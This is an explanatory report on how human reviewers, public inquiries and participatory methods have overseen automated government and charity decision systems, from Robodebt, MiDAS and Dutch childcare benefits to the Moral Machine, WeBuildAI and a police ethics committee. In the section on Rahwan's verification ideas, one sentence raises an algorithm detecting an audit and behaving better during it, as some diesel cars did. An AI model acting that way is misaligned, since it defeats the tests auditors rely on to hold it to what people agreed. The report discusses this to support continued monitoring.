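Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a more encouraging record. Since August 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A call screener who has heard the allegation then recommends whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves a decision not to carry one out.

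For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some incorrect data, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The fault accidentally tested the screeners, much as an agency might test its reviewers by planting errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

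The screeners could do this without knowing about the fault. A screener who has just heard a worrying account, and can look up the family's history herself, might well investigate despite a score of 4. The finding shows that screeners had useful evidence of their own and still used it alongside the tool, but not that they would notice an error in the records, because they would be relying on the same records as the tool.

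Other officials have followed miscalculated advice more readily. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied sentencing guidelines, a much simpler kind of tool. They found that errors in calculating the recommended sentence affected the sentence the judge imposed.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, used four years of records and staff interviews to study whether Allegheny's screeners also made the tool's decisions fairer. If the tool had decided alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9 points. Screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for information the tool lacked.

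County officials objected that this comparison was hypothetical because the tool was never supposed to decide alone, the Associated Press reported in 2022. The comparison is hypothetical, but measuring what a reviewer contributes requires one like it. A more serious problem is that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Screeners could narrow it by overlooking Black children in danger or by investigating white families without good reason. Cheng and colleagues report more mixed results on accuracy, which is hard to judge because the tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, and the county is more likely to do that after an investigation.

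Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan studied the same county and found that racial disparities narrowed after it introduced the tool, which two of them had helped to develop. They compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Both findings could be right if the screeners and the tool each corrected some of the other's bias.

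### One profile in 200

Advisers in Poland's job centres almost never overrode the algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. They changed 0.58% of its results, or about one in 170, according to official figures cited in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon.

Advisers met each client, so they were better placed than the bail judges to notice something the algorithm had missed. However, they had heavy caseloads and reluctant managers, and they had to justify changing a result but not accepting it. At a change rate of 0.58%, an adviser who profiled 500 people in a year would have changed about three results.

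Rubber-stamping is the more likely explanation for the figure, given the working conditions in the offices and how crude it is to sort every unemployed person in the country into three groups. But the figure alone would also be consistent with an algorithm that was right 99.4% of the time.

In June 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, had to specify by statute which data the profiling could use. The government abolished the system in 2019, though not because of the overrides.

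### What the officials had to work with

The table compares the five settings. In the Polish and Kentucky cases, nobody has measured whether the overrides were right.

| Setting | Tool | What the official knew beyond the score | What an override required | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky bail | Some form since the 1970s; 2011 version used until mid-2013 | A short account by telephone | A few words | Judges moved towards the recommendation, then drifted back |
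| Virginia sentencing | Statewide since 2002 | The facts of a completed criminal case | The judge's own discretion | No detectable gain in safety |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Since the mid-2000s; studied version used from 2016 to 2020 | A written report, then a hearing of under five minutes | Nothing | About one judge in ten beat the tool |
| Allegheny child protection | Since 2016 | The caller's allegation and the family's records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Screeners followed wrong scores less often |
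| Polish job centres | 2014 to 2019 | A meeting with the client | A justification, and a manager who tolerated it | Advisers changed about one result in 170 |

Freedom to override a tool was not enough to improve decisions. The mid-Atlantic judges could depart from the tool for any reason, and most of them made its decisions worse. Allegheny's screeners had less freedom with the highest scores, but they had just heard information that the tool lacked. Polish advisers also had such information from meeting their clients, but acting on it was apparently too burdensome.

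Training may also matter. In the Colorado child-protection trial, which found signs of less harm to children, managers encouraged staff to consult the tool. Almog notes that staff also learned what they could judge better than the tool could. Many of Virginia's judges barely knew their tool, so they had a much weaker basis for deciding when to trust it. But child-protection staff differ from judges in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to training alone. For example, they can discuss a case with colleagues, and newspapers are unlikely to name them at the next election.

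An agency could learn much more from its overrides by recording the reason for each one at the time. In the invented benefit agency, the reviewer might enter "employer confirmed late wage report" for one claim and "claimant sounded honest" for another. The agency could then investigate a random sample of claims under each reason, along with some where the reviewer accepted the flag. It might find that nearly all the payments she released after calling an employer were legitimate, while her decisions to release payments because the claimant sounded honest were no better than chance. The agency would then know which overrides to encourage, even if her overall rate had not changed in years.

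## Official inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

Case records seldom show what officials knew. An official inquiry can often find out, because it can demand emails and legal advice and question the people who wrote them. Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands and the MiDAS system in Michigan all led to official investigations after governments had wrongly accused large numbers of people. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what any human reviewer did and could see, who knew about the error, and who bore the consequences.

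Inquiry findings can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because governments order inquiries only after something has gone wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 automated systems cause a scandal, and inquiries find that reviewers in all 10 lacked the information they needed. If reviewers in the other 990 lacked it too, the missing information doesn't explain why only those 10 caused a scandal.

### Robodebt and averaged income

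Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The Robodebt scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefit, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight, and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, she would seem to owe A$400 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, when she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but the method failed people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits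 for part of a year.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, then asked the person to show that she had not under-reported her income. If she couldn't, it demanded the money, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The demands went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received one in 2016 might have needed five-year-old payslips.

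Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand. They sometimes averaged income too, but according to the Royal Commission, quoted in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, they did so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and with other information to support the result. The government planned to apply the new measure to more than 850,000 cases, which officers would have needed over 40 years to check at the old rate.

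The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But having an official confirm each debt would not have solved the problem if the official could see only the annual figure. To find out whether the woman in the example had worked steadily, the official would have needed payslips or a call to the employer. The official would also have needed permission to reject averaging, the scheme's central method.

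### What Australian officials knew

Some officials knew about the legal problem before Robodebt began. In November 2014, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", LSJ reports. There is no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But the Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about the objection by March 2015, when a cabinet committee approved the scheme. Its papers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle, so the committee could not weigh the risk.

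By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. According to the Royal Commission, Serena Wilson of Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff that month and didn't tell them about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman later received the advice with an explanation that Human Services had changed how it would use averaging, so the earlier objection no longer applied. The Royal Commission found that Wilson knew this explanation was false. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services resumed it.

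Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members ruled against averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using it for everyone else. It stopped only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That advice came nearly five years after the first written warning.

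The preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. The Commission also criticised Stuart Robert, a minister who had defended the scheme in public, for citing debt-accuracy statistics that he knew could not be right. Robert told reporters that he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post.

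### What Robodebt cost, and who paid

Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Many never paid, so the government refunded a smaller amount, more than A$720 million for about 430,000 debts, and cancelled the rest. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

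Robodebt victims received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Their lawyers reopened that settlement because the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who chose an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, so someone who received a demand in 2016 could wait 12 years.

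The officials' cases also took years. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services staff in 2015 and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because the two officials' key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. A separate public-service inquiry had found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

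Justice Jonathan Beach, who approved the 2026 Robodebt settlement, criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. The introductory summary of his judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The compensation comes from public funds, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected to collect just over A$1 billion.

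### Dutch reviewers who didn't know why

The Dutch childcare allowance had human reviewers at the point where Robodebt had none. The allowance helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. The benefits agency, part of the tax administration, pays it in advance and checks entitlement later, so a parent whose claim fails may have to repay a large sum. The agency had focused more on fraud since 2011, and it increased that focus after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

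*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the risk model that the benefits agency had used since 2013 to score childcare benefit applications. The model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, to give each application a score between 0 and 1. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. According to another account from the agency, staff checked nearly all applications that scored above 0.8 and some that scored lower.

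The reviewer looked at the parent's data and could contact her, ask for documents and withhold the payment. But the software did not show which indicators had produced the score, and the tax administration confirmed that reviewers did not know why the software had selected a file. A reviewer could therefore check whether a parent had reported her childcare hours correctly, but not whether the software had flagged her for being foreign.

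Hiding the model's reasons can make a reviewer examine the whole file. If she knows that the model flagged it because of the distance between home and nursery, she may look only at that. But this reviewer could infer that something was probably wrong with every file in her queue, and she had no information she could use to test that.

### The role of nationality

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority confirmed from the agency's documents that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said the model had used it since 2013. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch. The agency's director said that being foreign raised the score but couldn't produce a high score by itself.

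The agency had a legitimate reason to know an applicant's nationality, because foreigners qualify for the allowance only if they are lawfully resident. However, the model did not take into account whether residence was lawful. The authority concluded that the agency could have used less intrusive information, and that using nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. By then the agency had removed the indicator because, when staff retrained the model in 2018, nationality no longer helped to predict incorrect applications.

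Officials also used nationality without the model. In July 2013 they asked for a monthly list of applicants' nationalities to spot sudden increases in applications from particular groups. In two fraud investigations they obtained data on everyone of a particular nationality who was claiming the allowance. The authority found this use discriminatory too, but it couldn't establish how often the monthly searches were run, because an employee had deleted them, citing data protection rules. In these investigations, people chose whom to suspect, so adding a human reviewer to the model would not have helped.

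The risk model probably accounts for only part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent about 1,200 a year to reviewers, a small number compared with 583,000 households. Much of the damage came from how the agency and the courts interpreted the law. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the entire allowance for the year, so even a reviewer who correctly spotted the missing payment could trigger a ruinous demand for repayment.

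A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It held ministers, the tax administration, the courts and parliament responsible, because parliament had passed the strict law and the courts had upheld the tax administration's harsh interpretation of it for years.

### Who knew, and what followed

In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the agency was treating parents too harshly. In April of that year the data protection authority received a tip about the agency's use of nationality. In July the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The agency kept using the nationality indicator for more than a year after this denial. In April 2019 the agency's director admitted that the denial was incorrect or incomplete.

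The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before elections were due, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister afterwards. The government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and had to set up a large organisation to assess the claims. In December 2021 the state secretary for finance, who had already accepted the authority's conclusions, wrote to parliament about its decision on penalties (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, which went to the treasury and so stayed within the state.

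### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), the contract to build it was worth more than $47 million, and the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. MiDAS compared records from employers and claimants. When the records conflicted, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which she might have had no reason to check, and gave her 10 days to reply. She then received a letter accusing her of fraud. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the state began taking money from her wages and tax refunds. The law set the penalty at 400%.

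MiDAS also averaged income across each quarter. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, MiDAS attributed $500 to each of the 13 weeks, so she appeared to have been working during the eight weeks when she claimed benefits.

In most cases nobody reviewed the finding. In the rest, the computer flagged the case and a staff member had some involvement. Michigan later reviewed both groups of cases, as the table shows.

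| | Decided by computer | Some staff involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier review: cases examined | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Earlier review: findings reversed | 93% | 47.5% |
| Final review: cases examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Final review: findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

The earlier figures come from a December 2016 review, described in a newspaper report copied in the AI Incident Database, and from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 85% figure is the better estimate of the system's error rate because it covers all the computer-decided cases that nobody had appealed. If those include the 22,427 cases from the first review,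 about 75% of the rest were reversed. The 93% figure is the best known, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gives it as the error rate.

### Why 85% and 44% don't measure human review

The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates may not be the result of human involvement, because the agency did not choose at random which cases staff would see. Staff may have received more cases in which the claimant had replied to the questionnaire, for example, or in which the evidence of fraud was stronger. The flags in those cases could then have been right more often even before staff looked at them.

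The two groups also exclude 4,955 cases that had gone to appeal. If claimants appealed more often after an investigator had contacted them, the review would have missed more of the investigators' mistakes than the computer's. The agency also seems to have changed its definition of the staff group. In May 2017 it counted roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", but in August it counted 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. Neither phrase means that anyone had read the file closely, so the comparison is weak evidence about meaningful involvement.

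A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. These people had still been falsely accused and given a penalty several times larger than the overpayment. The 85% is an error rate for fraud findings, and the share of people who owed nothing must have been lower.

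The agency's reasons for reversing its decisions are more informative about the reviewers than the totals are. In the staff-involved cases it had examined by May 2017, 72% of the reversals were made because wages had been averaged, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of them may have been correct. Only about 13% of the cases examined were reversed for other reasons. Most of the staff's mistakes therefore came from a rule that they had applied along with the computer. Checking each file more carefully would not have corrected these mistakes if the staff believed that averaging was acceptable.

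Another 15% of the reversals, about 1,000 cases, came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A reviewer with enough time to phone claimants might have prevented these errors. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file.

Michigan reversed about 44,000 findings overall, including nearly 10,000 in which staff had played some part. Even if staff involvement accounts for the whole difference between the 85% reversal rate without it and the 44% rate with it, almost half the findings staff handled were still reversed.

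### What happened to Michigan's officials and claimants

The review examined individual cases and did not try to find out which managers had known about the errors. But there was a warning sign in the agency's accounts, where the fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after nearly two years. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported. A new law then required a person to verify every fraud finding.

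Claimants had already lost wages and tax refunds, and some faced criminal charges. The state dropped charges against 186 people in July 2017, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund $21M*. By February 2019 it had refunded more than $20.8 million but was still trying to find about 500 people it owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Claimants who sued for the wider damage won a $20 million settlement after nearly nine years. The state, not the companies that built MiDAS, paid the refunds and the settlement.

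### Consequences that came too late to deter

Rahwan's argument holds only if officials expect consequences when they decide how carefully to work. The dates make it hard to believe that officials in these cases expected any.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System began | 2015 | 2013 (risk model) | October 2013 |
| Harmful practice ended | Late 2019 | October 2018 (nationality indicator) | August 2015 |
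| Senior figures faced public consequences | July 2023, Royal Commission findings | January 2021, government resigned | January 2017, director reassigned |
| Later outcome | March 2026, two corruption findings | December 2021, fine for the tax administration | By 2024, $20 million settlement |

The corruption finding against Withnell came eleven years after his conduct. Claimants faced much shorter deadlines. In Michigan, they had 10 days to answer a questionnaire and 30 days to appeal before the state started taking their wages, while the agency's director stayed in the job for more than three years after the system began.

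The consequences for officials were also uncertain and often mild. Robodebt led to findings against only some of the officials involved, and nobody was prosecuted as a result of the corruption investigation. Even an official who could have foreseen these outcomes in 2013 or 2015 would have weighed a small chance of a damaged reputation years later against immediate pressure to deliver savings or catch fraud. In Australia and Michigan, false accusations looked like success for a while because each one added to the money the agency expected to collect.

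Slow sanctions can also encourage concealment. By January 2017, an official who revealed the 2014 legal advice would have exposed her own department to blame for a scheme that had been running for more than a year. The Dutch tax administration was in a similar position when it denied using nationality. If officials expect punishment for an error but think they can hide it, harsher penalties may make them more secretive without making them more careful. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing legal advice and error rates before anyone has a mistake to hide.

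Blame eventually fell mainly on senior officials, ministers and institutions. Front-line reviewers didn't become moral crumple zones, partly because so few of them had made the decisions. This at least put the consequences closer to the people who had control. No reviewer seems to have faced a prompt, personal sanction, so these cases provide little evidence about whether one would make a reviewer check her files.

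Inquiries also cannot show how often accountability works, because they examine cases in which fear of consequences failed to prevent harm. If a manager in another agency had read a legal warning, feared an inquiry and abandoned a scheme like Robodebt before it started, no commission would have investigated.

Despite this experience, Australia now has a similar arrangement. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned that the country risked repeating Robodebt, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. The government uses a tool to decide how much home care older people receive. The centre says the tool often underestimates what they need, and that the assessors who meet them may not correct its result. A bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review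 was still before the House of Representatives.

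## Attempts to give the public a say in how algorithms decide

Many Australians learned about income averaging only when they received a demand for money. If the government had first asked people with irregular work about the method, some could have explained why it would produce false debts. Society in the loop would give people that chance before an agency started using a system, and Rahwan describes what this approach would require.

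People must be able to state their values in a form that engineers can use. Rahwan observes that lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting moral hazards but can't always describe what they want precisely enough for engineers to build it. "Don't leave honest families without rent money" is a clear value, but programmers at the invented benefit agency need an instruction such as "stop no payment until an official has called the employer".

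Society must also measure the burdens a system imposes on third parties, and negotiate who should bear them. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every accident, but nobody could drive, so regulators look for a balance that people accept and adjust it as they learn. He mentions two ways to negotiate such trade-offs. One is to combine people's preferences with a voting rule. The other, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask which rules people would choose if they didn't know what their position in society would be. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a taxpayer or a wrongly flagged claimant would probably refuse to let the agency stop payments before a review, because losing her home would be much worse than paying slightly more tax.

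Finally, people must be able to verify that the system keeps to what they agreed. Rahwan thinks they would learn little from reading the source code, because discrimination often comes from how an algorithm interacts with its data. He wants auditors to test how the system behaves, for example by sending invented job applications to a recruitment tool. But a system might detect a test and behave better during it, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests, so he wants monitoring to continue once the system is in use.

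### Forty million answers about crashing cars

The largest attempt to collect people's values is the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan and his colleagues launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose who would die. In one dilemma, the car could carry on and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside.

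Each session contained 13 dilemmas. The website varied nine factors: whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor mattered by itself.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three groups with similar preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in the group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the one that includes Latin America. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare characters of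 high social status.

The Moral Machine turns values into numbers that an engineer could use, but some of those numbers describe preferences that a government should not adopt. Visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. Even the preference for sparing the young conflicts with rules a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which would prohibit driverless cars from distinguishing between people by age. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers needn't follow public opinion here. But they warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult.

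"The Moral Machine experiment" acknowledges that visitors to its website chose to take part, so policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what society wants. In every dilemma, visitors knew for certain who would die, whereas real designers have to distribute small risks among people they can't identify.

People who click on a picture to show which outcome they prefer haven't agreed to live under a rule that produces it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, even when they imagined themselves in the car with their own child. Yet they preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers, and they disapproved of regulations that would enforce the sacrifice, so a survey of only their moral preferences would have wrongly suggested that they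 supported such regulations.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the more basic objection that preferences are facts about people, and adding them up may not show what a machine ought to do. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad has said that the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences, but others later treated its data as a test of whether an algorithm behaves morally.

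Awad and colleagues reply that even a rule that ethicists agreed was right would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to buy the cars. This is a good reason to ask people what they think, but it doesn't justify building their answers directly into a system. A survey might well have found that most Dutch taxpayers were happy for the benefits agency to check foreigners first, but the practice would still have been unlawful.

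### A food charity's voting models

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could decide new dilemmas. The system fits a model to each person's answers to predict what that person would choose in a new dilemma, then combines the models to reach a decision. Some of the same researchers later applied the approach to 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers deliver surplus food. When a shop offers a donation, the charity has to choose which of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries, should receive it.

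The project became known as WeBuildAI. The planned voters were a few dozen stakeholders, including representatives of donors and recipient organisations, volunteers, and the charity's staff. Each person chose between pairs of possible recipients, such as a pantry ten minutes away that received food last week and a pantry in a poorer area, half an hour away, that has had none for a month. These choices trained a model of how that person weighs distance against need. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the system then combines these rankings by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

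Min Kyung Lee and her colleagues reported in 2019 that participants felt confident their models represented their beliefs and considered the resulting process fairer. Lee's team also reported that the algorithm distributed donations better, and that building it had exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff made decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can align an algorithm's output with local values.

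WeBuildAI got further than the Moral Machine because its participants knew the service, could see the trade-off between distance and need, and settled it with a voting rule that the charity could use. It is still weak evidence about public decisions. A few dozen people who all wanted to feed the hungry had much less to disagree about than taxpayers and benefit claimants do. The organisations that served the people who would eat the food had models, but those people had none of their own. A participant can also feel confident in her model without being able to check how it ranks recipients when she isn't there.

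### How the counting rule chooses the winner

Suppose seven stakeholders rank three food pantries. A is the closest, C serves the poorest area, and B is somewhere in between.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If only first choices count, A wins with three votes, against two each for B and C. The Borda rule gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. B then wins with 9 points (3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1), and A and C get 6 each. The Borda result seems better here, because four of the seven people put A last. Someone had to choose the counting rule before the models produced their rankings, and that choice helped decide where the food went, just as the votes did.

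The Borda rule can also overrule a majority. Suppose four people rank the pantries A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A. B wins with 10 points to A's 8, although most people prefer A. If A's supporters expect this, they can falsely rank B last. A still has 8 points, but B falls to 6 and C rises to 7, so A wins, and the rule protects the smaller group only if the larger one is honest. This is harder to do in WeBuildAI, because people would have to give false answers throughout the series of comparisons used to build their models, rather than lie about one ranking.

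Averaging people's preferences can give a minority less than a proportional say. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal to average the weights that Moral Machine users gave to features such as age and number of lives. The paper models a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group. In this model, a minority of 30% gets its way in less than 30% of the cases where the groups disagree, and its share falls as the groups move further apart.

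| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes won by a 30% minority |
| --- | --- |
| 33% | 28% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

These figures apply when everyone reports their preferences honestly. If the groups misreport their preferences to get their way, the majority can exaggerate its position enough to cancel out whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group can gain by changing its report.

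Drawing one person at random and following her preferences would give the minority its 30%, and nobody would gain by lying. But in a benefit office, whether a claimant kept her rent money would then depend on who was drawn. Feffer and colleagues discuss methods based on medians, which are harder to manipulate, but they also want disadvantaged groups to have a real voice and people to discuss their disagreements before anyone counts votes.

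Minorities can do better when there is a budget to divide. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a funding process based on the Method of Equal Shares. Each voter controls an equal share of the budget, and a project gets money if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With ten voters and €100,000, three people who agree can fund a €30,000 project even if the other seven would prefer something else. A committee of citizens defined the kinds of benefit that projects should bring, and these became settings in the algorithm that influenced which projects got money. Each participant then got a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent her share, a simple way to let people verify the result.

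The benefit agency couldn't easily copy this for its fraud cut-off, because it has to use the same cut-off for everyone and can't give three-tenths of the decision to the people who want a higher one.

### A police ethics committee with no vote

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had a standing ethics committee for its data projects since 2019. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises the chief constable and, on projects that aren't purely operational, the elected commissioner who oversees the force. It can recommend approving, changing or rejecting a project, or ask the developers for more information, such as how the police will use a model. The chief constable and commissioner must consider its advice but don't have to follow it, and they ordinarily give reasons if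 they don't. In exceptional cases, such as those involving national security, the chief constable can withhold a project from the committee.

The committee's terms provide for data scientists, a human rights expert, a representative of a campaign group, and four local residents who need no particular qualification. Members are unpaid. The commissioner chooses most of them with the chief constable's agreement, and the two can jointly remove a member. The committee meets in private, typically every three months, and normally gets its papers a week beforehand. The commissioner publishes the papers and minutes online unless they are confidential.

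The committee depends on the police for most of what it knows. In 2020, a comment on a modern slavery project included a request for outside legal advice to replace what appeared to be internal advice. According to the reply published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020), the police's own joint legal service had advised on the project, and it wasn't clear what anyone would gain from a separate opinion. The committee had no budget of its own, so it couldn't pay for one.

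### What the police did with the advice

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on 26 interviews and the committee's minutes. Oswald chairs the committee, which is a reason for some caution about her team's favourable conclusions, although the study also reports sharp criticism.

The committee most clearly influenced a national project that tried to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. It objected to the project's low accuracy, which a police representative put at 54%. The developers later found a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. The same representative said the developers shelved the project partly because of the committee.

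The committee also changed a model that predicts which offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes. Its members were concerned about stop-and-search records, because the police stop some groups disproportionately often. The developers removed the records of searches that had found nothing, and a police representative said the model was no less accurate without them. The committee may have to argue about the model's data again. The original model left out people who were only suspects, but an internal evaluation in 2022 recommended including them, and the two sides were still discussing this in 2024.

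The committee was much less effective at checking systems in use. When the police evaluated the same model between September 2021 and April 2022, it had an accuracy of 92%, but only 38% of the people it flagged were correctly flagged. Accuracy can be high despite this because few offenders move on to such crimes, so a model can be right about most people just by not flagging them. The minutes record no comment from the committee on the fall in the second figure since the model's first tests. Offender managers apparently made little use of the model, which limited the harm, and a rebuilt version did better in early tests. The committee had no clear procedure for bringing live projects back for review, and no public document systematically recorded whether the police had followed its advice.

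In other ways the committee had more influence than its formal powers suggest. One police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which they didn't need. A member of the data lab said that before a proposal reached the committee, they sometimes warned colleagues how its members would react. The minutes can't show how many proposals were changed or dropped at that stage.

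The *Annual Report 2024/25* of the committee, now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, includes a more recent example. The force wanted a chatbot to answer calls to 101, the British police's non-emergency number. Panel members worried that callers might think they were talking to a person, and that the chatbot wouldn't cope with language difficulties or real emergencies. The force changed the chatbot so that it told callers it was not a real person and let them bypass it to speak to one.

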